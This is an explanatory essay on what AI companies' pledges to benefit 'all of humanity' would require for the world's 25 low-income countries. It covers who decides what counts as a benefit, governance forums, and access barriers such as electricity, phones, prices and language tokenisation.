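# What "Benefiting All of Humanity" Would Require for Low-Income Countries

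## What the companies promise and where low-income countries start

Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say they aim to benefit "all of humanity." Their best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions, write text and produce computer code on request. Humanity includes the people of the world's 25 low-income countries, most of them in Africa, where few people have used these products. Benefiting those countries would require solving technical problems with chips, power lines and languages, and settling the political questions of who decides, who pays and who keeps the money.

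### The mission statements

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, words the promise most broadly. Its *About* page gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The Charter also commits OpenAI to use whatever influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. The pledge covers only AGI, so a government in Niger or Malawi could not easily hold the company to it over the price or reach of an ordinary chatbot. The definition also matters to poor countries because work is the main thing most of their people have to sell, and AGI in this sense would do most paid work better than people do.

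Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, puts safety first. Its mission, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI." A transition could be safe in this sense without making Malawi any better off. Anthropic comes closer to addressing who benefits on its web page *Making AI systems you can rely on*. It describes itself there as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its legal charter. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the first value on the company's list is "Act for the global good."

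Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the developer of Gemini, states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, it also says it wants to enable "equitable access and adoption of our AI models." According to the page, the Raspberry Pi Foundation aims to use $10 million from Google's charitable arm to bring Experience AI, an AI course for schools, to more than 2 million young people across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That region includes rich countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates as well as the poorest countries in the world.

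None of the three companies says in these statements how it would measure benefit to a country, and none names an indicator, a starting point or a date. The first plans of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, do not do so either. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, expects it to invest at least $1 billion within a year in life sciences, jobs, resilience to AI's dangers and community programmes, but he sets aside no share for poor countries. Hardly any organisation puts indicators into a mission statement, so it matters more whether the companies have made more exact promises elsewhere, with a named giver, an amount, named recipients, a deadline and public reporting.

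### Which countries are low-income

The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by national income per person: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The low-income group had 25 members in mid-2026, including Rwanda, Malawi and Niger. In recent years, a country has been classified as low-income if its average income was roughly three dollars a day or less.

"Global South" is a much looser term that covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of them are not low-income. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines, for example, are all middle-income. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the most thorough study so far of what AI means for poorer countries, uses "developing countries" just as broadly, to cover 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

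This matters whenever a company presents a deal with Kenya or India as help for the world's poorest. Both countries are already substantial users of AI. By March 2024, India, Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and the United States were the five largest sources of traffic to ChatGPT. In Kenya, about 40% of formal firms with at least five employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from under 5% in 2022 and level with American firms. A company might well enter such markets for ordinary commercial reasons. A programme in Nairobi or Bengaluru can still reach very poor people, because many of the world's poor live in middle-income countries, but we can't infer anything from it about low-income countries such as Niger.

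### From chips to applications

An AI application is the last step in a long supply chain that starts with chips. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the specialised chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. The industry calls the chips and data centres together "compute". Developers use compute to build models, general systems that have learned from huge amounts of text, images and other data. The applications built on these models include chatbots, programs that read X-rays and phone lines that give farmers advice.

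Few firms control the first three links. The World Bank lists 17 leading AI companies that were publicly traded at the end of 2025. Eleven have their headquarters in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea, and one each in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The best-known private developers are also American (OpenAI and Anthropic) or Chinese (DeepSeek and Moonshot). The lead tends to reinforce itself, because skilled people attract firms and investors, who pay for research and start-ups that attract more skilled people. Private investors put $285 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, over 20 times as much as in China, which came second. The top fifteen countries for private investment included India but no low-income country.

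Many developing countries enter the chain far earlier, as producers of the minerals that go into the hardware.

Poor countries cannot soon compete with the leading AI companies because the sums involved are too large. The World Bank projects that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and its chart puts the amount at $775 billion. Argentina's economy produced $681 billion in 2025, Bangladesh's $458 billion and South Africa's $427 billion, and every low-income country has a smaller economy than any of these. The projected spending is also nearly twice the yearly output of Pakistan, a country of 250 million people. These comparisons give only a sense of scale, since they set company spending against national output.

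### Using a model without building one

Poor countries can still use AI, because running a model is very different from building one. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that store what it has learned, until its answers improve. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable available, costs billions of dollars, which only a handful of companies can afford. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Each answer uses very little compute, but every question adds to the cost, and somebody has to own the chips that run the model.

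A clinic in Malawi that wants help with diagnosis could send each question over the internet to a model in an American company's data centre. This is the more likely arrangement, since Africa has only a very small share of the world's compute. The clinic would need no special hardware, but the company would set the price and could end the service. The clinic could instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Nobody abroad could switch that model off, but a model small enough for the clinic's own computer would usually contain less knowledge. An existing model can also be adapted to a particular task or language through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that costs far less than training from scratch.

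The World Bank builds its advice on these differences, in a scheme of three steps that it calls adopt, adapt and advance.

To *adopt* is to use existing tools unchanged. The bank considers this necessary but not enough, because a tool that works in one country can fail in another. An AI system that screens for an eye complication of diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, another system, trained on data from high-income countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests.

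To *adapt* AI is to fit it to local languages, laws and conditions, often by building on an open-weight model. The bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest gains. Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia are regional examples. Adaptation can also be much more modest, as with Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses crop disease offline.

To *advance* is to build new frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. The bank considers this unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future, but it points to early efforts such as Sarvam AI in India and InkubaLM in sub-Saharan Africa. Their makers trained both from scratch to handle local languages better. In the World Bank (2026) announcement, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, said of AI that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits."

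This is hard to dispute on cost, but it creates dependence. A country that stops at the second step relies on models that others have built and chosen to share, and the proportion of important new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020. If that continues, low-income countries will increasingly have to choose between adapting models on the owners' terms and working with older ones. The World Bank acknowledges this dependence and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last.

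### How many people use AI

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to researchers Liu and Wang, whose figures the World Bank uses. The rate in lower-middle-income countries was about seven times the low-income rate, and the rate in high-income countries was about 36 times the low-income rate. These figures cover only people who are already online. If one person in three were online, 0.7% of internet users would be about one person in 430.

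The good news about AI's spread in "developing countries" is mostly about middle-income countries. According to the World Bank, the internet reached 3% of people in developing countries six years after it reached 3% in rich ones, while for ChatGPT the gap was five months. Middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Both findings are impressive, but both could be true even if almost no one in a low-income country such as Niger used ChatGPT.

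The Liu and Wang figures cover one product and are more than a year and a half old. Microsoft publishes a newer series on the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in a given period. Data through the first quarter of 2026 are in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). For the second quarter, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Microsoft's world figure of 18.8% and the two regional averages in the last row of the table, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

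| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio of the northern rate to the southern rate barely changed, from 1.75 at the start of the series to 1.78 at the end. Southern adoption is growing at nearly the same relative speed from a lower base, which is too slow to catch up.

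The series has two weaknesses as a guide to the poorest countries. First, it has no separate average for the low-income group, and India, Indonesia and Brazil weigh heavily in the southern average. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, comes closest, noting that adoption is below 10% in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Second, Microsoft corrects usage data from its own software for the mix of devices, internet access and population, and the estimates depend more on this correction where people own few computers.

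Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely with the method. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares that figure, the share of online adults who said they had used an AI tool in the past month, with an estimate of 8.7% from another major report. The survey behind the higher figure leaves out everyone who is offline. Comparing figures from different series therefore can't show whether use in a country is rising or falling. For low-income countries as a group, 0.7% in April 2025 is still the most direct measurement available, and use there has very probably grown since.

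Surveys of firms also leave out low-income countries. The World Bank asked businesses about AI in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States, none of which is low-income.

Governments in low-income countries have also done little to prepare for AI. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A government can publish a strategy and do nothing, or act without one, but a ministry that has not worked out what it wants from AI is in a weak position when a company makes an offer.

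### What benefit would require

For the promise to come true in these 25 countries, their people and governments would first need a say in what counts as a benefit. They would need access that works with the electricity, phones, incomes and languages they have, and that no company or foreign government blocks. Somebody would have to check that this access makes people healthier, better educated or better off. The countries would need reliable computing power, whether owned, rented or shared. Poorer economies that depend on call centres and back-office work would need a way to cope with losing those jobs. The people who supply and label data for AI companies would need fair terms, and some of the AI revenue would have to reach countries that own none of the firms. Outsiders would also have to be able to check whether the companies kept any specific promises they have made on these points.

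## Who decides what counts as a benefit

A promise to benefit a country is vague until someone specifies the benefit. With the same money, a company could give Malawi a tutoring app in English, a phone line in Chichewa for farmers, or cheap cloud services for its banks. Each would help different people, but all three would look successful in a report that only counted users. The company, the recipient government or the people affected could choose among them.

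### When the company decides

The companies currently decide by default, since their mission statements name nobody else who has a say. There is a reasonable case for this. A company's engineers know best what a model can do and where it fails. The company also spends its own money and can launch a service in forty countries without negotiating in each one. Mobile phones spread through Africa largely because firms sold people something they were willing to pay for, and no committee had to define the benefit first.

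Companies tend to define benefits around their own products. In the mid-2010s Facebook offered Free Basics, which gave phone users in dozens of poorer countries free access to a small set of websites, including Facebook. The company presented it as a way to bring people online. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned Free Basics by prohibiting operators from charging different prices for different online content, but the service continued in many African countries. Whether people got the internet or Facebook's selection from it depended mostly on whether their regulator was able and willing to refuse the service.

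In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that technology corporations, by offering AI as the solution to social problems, gain a kind of control similar to what colonial governments took by force. She says they build their tools around Western values and interests, and African countries import them with little scrutiny. She argues that these tools suit African problems badly, crowd out local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where Africa's people live. She says the company used it to appoint itself the authority on the continent's population.

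Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac made a related case in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, one of the companies that promise to benefit humanity. The paper uses "coloniality", the idea that colonial relations of power outlast colonial rule, to anticipate harm from AI. It describes a pattern of "beta-testing", in which firms try out unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection, and cites Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. It is also wary of "AI for good" projects in which outsiders pick both the problem and the solution. One remedy it proposes is "reverse tutelage", in which the people who build AI learn from those at its margins instead of only teaching them.

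Both papers argue from history and selected cases, and neither measures how often imported tools do harm. Their claim about dependence is easy to support because few firms control chips and frontier models. Their claim that foreign tools fit badly is true of some, such as the eye-screening system that rejected nurses' photographs, but it needs checking tool by tool. The comparison with colonial rule is weaker for consumer products such as chatbots, which a Kenyan user can delete, than for AI that a bank or ministry uses on people, who may never find out and usually can't opt out.

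### When the government decides

Unlike a company's customers, a government can bargain for the whole country, fit a tool into its clinics and schools, or refuse it, as India did. In a democracy, voters can also replace a government that chooses badly. Aid donors accepted much of this reasoning in 2005, when they agreed in Paris to let recipient countries set their own development priorities.

Many governments lack the staff to use this power, though. In remarks reported by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said this shortage of people who can oversee AI is one of the divides that get too little attention. According to the same account, developing countries need help with evaluating AI, setting standards for buying it and reporting incidents. When a ministry lacks these skills, the vendor in practice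 decides what the contract is for.

A government's interests can also differ from those of its people. The low-income group includes North Korea, Eritrea and Syria, as well as Sudan, which has been at war since 2023. After war broke out in Tigray in November 2020, Ethiopia's federal authorities kept most of the region without phone or internet service for much of the next two years. Giving AI to such a government "for the benefit of its people" might help it surveil them.

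### When the affected communities decide

The people who will live with a system know things that staff at headquarters and officials in the capital don't, such as when the power fails or which language a grandmother answers in. They are also the ones harmed if it goes wrong.

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make the political version of this argument in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (July 2026). They say that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without any power over the result. They conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy."

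They want the UN to end what they call AI extractivism, hold corporations to account, write fairer rules for data and invest in public computing power. They also want it to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements that gives every country duties but expects more from those with more means and more responsibility for the problem. Applying this principle to AI would make helping poor countries an obligation rather than a gift.

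The concentration of AI computing infrastructure is not much disputed. The American and Chinese share is also put at roughly 90% in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). It is less clear whom the coalitions speak for, since no electorate chose them and opinion in the South varies widely. Two weeks after the statement, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told a conference in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunity, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

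Good evidence on what happens when outsiders hand decisions to villages comes from ordinary aid, not AI. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied a project in Sierra Leone, a low-income country, that gave randomly chosen villages grants and helped them plan how to spend the money, with a particular push to include women and young people. About four years later, these villages had better public facilities and more trade than the comparison villages, but women and young people had no more say in village decisions than before. With AI, a village also can't negotiate the price of a foreign model or inspect how it works.

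It would make sense to divide the decision. The people affected would say which problem matters and whether the result helped, the government would hold the contract and could end it, and the company would have to disclose what its tool does badly. This would not protect people whose government is itself the danger. In those countries, a company would do better to work through clinics, universities or aid groups, or to stay out. If a company reports accounts opened or people trained when the ministry or the users had asked for something else, that is a sign it has kept the decision for itself.

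### Irrelevance or a lifeline

All of this assumes that poor countries will have something to bargain with. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that they may not, because a lender, insurer or large buyer that relies on AI needs people whose identity, transactions and output it can record, compare and audit. The paper calls such people "machine-legible". A woman who sells tomatoes for cash in a Malawian market may be hard-working and creditworthy, but she leaves few records, so she is economically invisible to the system.

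Without the loan or contract, she produces fewer records, which can make the next refusal more likely. On this view, the immediate danger for people like her is being left out of the economy, which could happen long before any machine can do their work.

Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures for a world with artificial general intelligence. In the best, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that a person's birthplace no longer matters. In the worst, rich economies no longer need most people elsewhere. Colonial rule was brutal but depended on people's labour, whereas an automated economy might need only the land and minerals. Lechuga López and Lara consider a middle path most plausible, in which inequality deepens gradually and well-connected elites in poor countries remain part of the global economy while the poorest drop out of it.

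Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, draws nearly the opposite lesson. "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it," he said in the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, and could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs, compared with 18.7%. By these estimates, developing countries have nearly as much to gain as rich ones and much less to lose. In its announcement, the bank even says they could achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if governments act fast.

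The job figures do not refute the Invisibility Hypothesis, which is not about losing jobs to machines, and they may even be consistent with it. Fewer jobs are at risk in poor countries largely because fewer people there do office work on computers. Less computer work also means fewer digital records, and under the hypothesis that shortage would leave people out. The figures also combine low- and middle-income countries, so they are of little use for judging Niger or Malawi in particular.

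Gill's optimism also comes with a large condition. In June 2026 he wrote that AI might leave poor countries even further behind rich ones unless they had what they needed to use it, as quoted in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Both sides therefore expect countries without electricity, connectivity and working institutions to miss out on AI's benefits. They differ over how likely those countries are to get these things in time, and over what else is needed. Gill advises countries to hurry. That is sensible for a ministry choosing a cheap tool it can later drop, but riskier for one signing a ten-year contract, since a seller who knows the buyer feels rushed can ask for more.

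Lechuga López and Lara do not test their hypothesis on data, but a case in Togo bears on it. In 2020 the government of Togo, then a low-income country, wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues, in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), used phone records to estimate who was poor. Their method left out 4–21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government had considered, which selected people by where they lived, but 9–35% more than a full register would have.

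AI can make invisible people visible, at least if they have a phone. But Togo's government was looking for the poorest people, and a commercial lender has no particular reason to do so. The Invisibility Hypothesis would gain support if small farmers and traders began to lose loans, insurance or contracts as the firms they deal with adopted AI. For now, it is a plausible warning about how people could be excluded, but the claim about whole populations becoming irrelevant is much more speculative.

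### Where poor countries have a formal voice

Governments have set up several international forums on AI since 2023. The table shows what each can decide and how many of the 25 low-income countries take part. The income groups come from the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a copy of the World Bank's July list.

| Forum | What it can decide | Low-income countries |
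|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Shared aims, all voluntary | 4 of the first 87 countries to endorse it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first met July 2026) | Nothing binding; the co-chairs publish a summary | All 25 may attend |
| UN scientific panel on AI (appointed February 2026) | What the evidence shows, but not policy | 3 of 40 members, serving as individuals |
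| World AI Cooperation Organization (founded July 2026) | Joint programmes; no announced power to bind anyone | 3 or 4 of the first 37 signatories |
| African Union | A continental strategy that members carry out themselves | 21 of 55 members |

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in the Global South. Companies made some voluntary pledges there, separate from the governments' declaration. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle of "welfare for all" but does not commit any signatory to provide it, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note of" charters, platforms and playbooks but do not promise computing power or money. Nolan observes that the signatories also sidestepped the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries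 and corporations.

The low-income countries on the published list are Ethiopia, the Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda. Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the declaration a few days later, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and one more country had joined by March, so at most five low-income countries had endorsed it by then. The United States and China both signed, which the wording made easy. At the same summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and instead offered poorer countries "sovereign AI capability", by which he meant building their own systems on American technology.

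**The United Nations.** The General Assembly created both the Dialogue and the panel in August 2025. The Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table," Secretary-General António Guterres said in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), an announcement from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva, so at least 30 of the 193 member states sent none. Anywhere from almost none to all of the 25 low-income countries could have attended.

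Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, acknowledged criticism that the meeting could not accommodate every member state, according to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups. Donors paid travel costs for some participants from developing countries. The second session will be in New York in May 2027. In a policy brief for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries' governments, Narayanan and Danish argue that visas and distance keep people away from both host cities. They want the third session held in the Global South.

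The United Nations says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" because countries can take part on an equal footing if nobody is bargaining over a text. This has some merit, since a small delegation from Burundi would struggle in a long negotiation against the United States or China. But it also means that no country leaves with an obligation. Guterres pressed for a Global Fund for AI at the Geneva meeting, but the Dialogue has no power to create one. Its influence is on how benefits are described. Developing countries had complained in the preparatory talks about missing infrastructure, connections and skills, and the co-chairs' summary from July calls for building "capacity, not access alone", which is a more demanding definition of benefit than a company's count of users.

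The scientific panel could matter more over time because it can influence what counts as evidence that AI helps. The United Nations chose its 40 members from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Three members come from low-income countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda), according to the nationalities listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Three in 40 is slightly below those countries' share of the world's population, roughly one in eleven. But members do not represent their governments. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg who also founded an AI centre at home. In a statement published by AI4D, an African research network, he promised to push for assessments that reflect life in developing countries.

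**China's organisation.** Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI "for the benefit of all humanity", almost the phrase the American companies use. The announcement mentions no power to make binding rules and does not explain how members vote. The offers to poor countries so far are practical. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI and wider access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Other members have their own aims. Russia's deputy prime minister said Moscow hoped to use its membership to promote Russian AI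 abroad.

The founders of WAICO included Ethiopia, Mozambique and "Congo", which could mean either the low-income Democratic Republic of the Congo or its richer neighbour. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Togo signed too, a month after it had left the low-income group. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes Togo's move mainly to a census that cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per person on paper. By the end of July, at least 18 of the 25 low-income countries had joined neither WAICO nor the New Delhi Declaration. Pax Silica, the rival American-led group on chip supply chains, had no low-income members.

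**The African Union** is the only one of the forums in which low-income countries form a large bloc. Its ministers endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Accra in July 2024, which urges members to direct AI towards African development needs and to write their own national strategies. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Sudan had no part in the decision because the Union had suspended them after military takeovers. The Union can give its members a common position to take to Geneva or Shanghai, but it can't make them act on it, and none of the leading AI companies is headquartered in a member state.

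## Access: electricity, devices, price, language and permission

A seat at talks in Geneva or Shanghai does little for people who cannot use AI at all. Suppose a nurse in rural Malawi wants to ask a chatbot about a drug dose. She needs electricity, a signal, a phone, and money for the data and the service. The model has to work in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, and its owner has to offer it in Malawi. These conditions block people roughly in that order, so a free subscription does not help someone without a phone.

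### Power and a signal

Fewer than half the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank. A phone needs very little power, and many people without electricity at home pay a kiosk to charge theirs. Schools and clinics have a harder time without a supply. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, so most could not run a tutoring program that needs both.

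Internet use is also low. ITU (2026) estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries are online, against 93% in high-income countries. Missing networks explain only part of this. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026), an announcement from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. These averages include richer countries such as Egypt and South Africa, so coverage and use are probably lower in the low-income countries.

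Text chatbots do not need fast networks. Five hundred typed questions and answers use a few megabytes, and the ITU estimates that the average mobile broadband subscriber in a low-income country already uses 3.4 gigabytes a month. 5G covers only 4% of people in these countries, but this lack of coverage matters for video and hardly at all for text.

Some places still have no signal because too few customers live there to pay for a mast. The World Bank suggests that operators share infrastructure in such areas and that governments license satellite services quickly, as Rwanda has done. Most villagers could not afford a satellite dish, but a school or clinic could share one with its neighbours.

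### A phone that can do the job

In low-income countries, 63% of adults own a mobile phone of some kind, according to the World Bank. ITU's figure is 57%, but it includes children from the age of ten. Far fewer people own a smartphone, which a chatbot app requires. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that 24% of Africa's population owned one in 2024, compared with 56% worldwide. *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* (Malinga, 2026) reports that 34% of women in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone and that they trail men, with a gap of 22%.

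The main obstacle is price. The World Bank estimates that a typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income in low-income countries and about 4% in high-income ones. Even an entry-level model cost about $39 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, or 26% of monthly output per person, according to TelecomLead. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) reports that people in low- and middle-income countries who did not use mobile internet most often cited affordability as the reason, mainly the cost of the device. In September, GSMA (2026) warned that smartphone component costs were soaring. AI contributes to the increase because its data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips.

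Governments can make phones cheaper by taxing them less. After Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled, according to the World Bank. Kenya was richer than today's low-income countries, though, and after a tax cut of that size a typical smartphone would still cost around half a month's income in Niger or Malawi. Letting people pay in small instalments helps more with the upfront cost than a tax cut does.

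Another way is to build AI services for the phones people already have. A farmer could dial a number and ask a question aloud. Software at the other end would turn the speech into text, a model would write an answer, and a synthetic voice would read it out. The farmer's phone needs no internet connection. This also works for people who cannot read, and there are many of them in countries where most children leave primary school without basic literacy.

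Errors add up over the steps of a voice call. If the speech recognition, the answer and the synthetic voice were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, only about 73% of calls would go right from start to finish. The farmer may not notice when a call goes wrong, because a misheard question can still get a fluent reply. A ministry, a charity or the phone company usually has to pay for the call.

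A small model that runs offline avoids both the call and the data charge. The developer can compress each parameter to about half a byte, so a model with four billion parameters fits into roughly two gigabytes. A clinic's laptop or a mid-priced phone can hold that, but many of the cheapest smartphones have only about two gigabytes of memory in total. An offline model also goes out of date unless someone replaces it.

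Rawat, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Next-Billion AI Index* that such practical matters limit the use of AI in poorer markets more than the models' ability does. They propose scoring AI systems on whether people can afford, run and trust them. The eleven founders, developers and other practitioners they interviewed, who build for these markets, found the scheme useful. Eleven interviews are thin evidence, and none was with a villager deciding whether to use the product. But the argument fits the figures on phones and connections, since a better model would not have connected the two thirds of people who are offline.

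### What an answer costs

The standard paid plan for ChatGPT costs $20 a month. Countries are classed as low-income if their average income is at most about $1,140 a year, or $95 a month. Someone earning $95 a month would spend 21% of it on the subscription. The same share of an average American's income would be nearly $1,500 a month. In Burundi, one of the poorest low-income countries, $20 is roughly the average monthly income.

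OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in 2025 for less than $5 a month, which would still take about 5% of income at the low-income threshold.

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by use instead. The provider charges per million tokens, which are the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. An English token is about four characters long. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day, 25 days a month. Each exchange takes about 2,000 tokens, because the model has to reread the earlier conversation as well as write the answer. That makes 500 exchanges and one million tokens a month.

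According to the World Bank, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 by late 2024. Stronger models cost more, and the table uses a price of $5 per million tokens for one. The table also shows the cost in a language that AI handles poorly. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from South Korea's AI safety institute and the UN Development Programme, reports that using such a language can cost up to five times as much as using English.

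| How the user pays for 500 exchanges | Cost per month | Share of a $95 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20.00 | 21% |
| Per use, basic model, in English | $0.07 | 0.1% |
| Per use, basic model, at five times the English cost | $0.35 | 0.4% |
| Per use, stronger model, in English | $5.00 | 5% |
| Per use, stronger model, at five times the English cost | $25.00 | 26% |

A basic model is therefore cheap enough for almost anyone who can get online, even in the most expensive languages. A stronger model is too expensive for many of them, and in the worst case paying for it per use costs more than the subscription. Mobile data also costs far more than the basic model. According to the ITU, a month of data takes 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, a UN category that includes nearly all low-income countries. The usual target is 2%. For someone with an income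 of $95 a month, 6.1% is about $5.80, more than 80 times the price of the basic model's tokens.

In practice our nurse in Malawi can't buy seven cents' worth of tokens. The provider sells to developers, who need a bank card and foreign currency. The World Bank notes that even firms in developing countries struggle to get these. A ministry, a phone company or a local app maker would have to buy tokens in bulk and pass them on, perhaps as part of a phone bundle.

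Free plans are simpler, and most people in poor countries are likely to first use AI through one. But these plans have usage limits, and the company can change or withdraw them at any time. They also leave the earlier obstacles in place. *Beyond Automation* (Lin, 2025) notes that free trials of paid chatbots in India did nothing about unreliable connections and old devices.

### Why some languages cost more

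Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens. Developers build the tokeniser from a huge sample of text. They start with bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and use an algorithm that repeatedly joins the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until it has a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Because the sample contains so much English, common English words become single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few tokens of its own, so the tokeniser splits its words into fragments.

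The script can make this worse. Computers usually store a Latin letter in one byte but a character of the Ethiopic script, used in Ethiopia and Eritrea, in three. The English word "hello" takes five bytes and is normally one token. The Amharic greeting *selam* is written with three Ethiopic characters, which take nine bytes, so a tokeniser whose vocabulary has no longer pieces of the word could need nine tokens. Chichewa uses the Latin alphabet, but its words often contain a lot of grammar. *Sindikudziwa* means "I don't know", and a tokeniser built mostly on English has to split it into several tokens.

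Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Speakers of languages that need more tokens pay more where the price is per token, wait longer for answers, and reach the model's limit on text length sooner.

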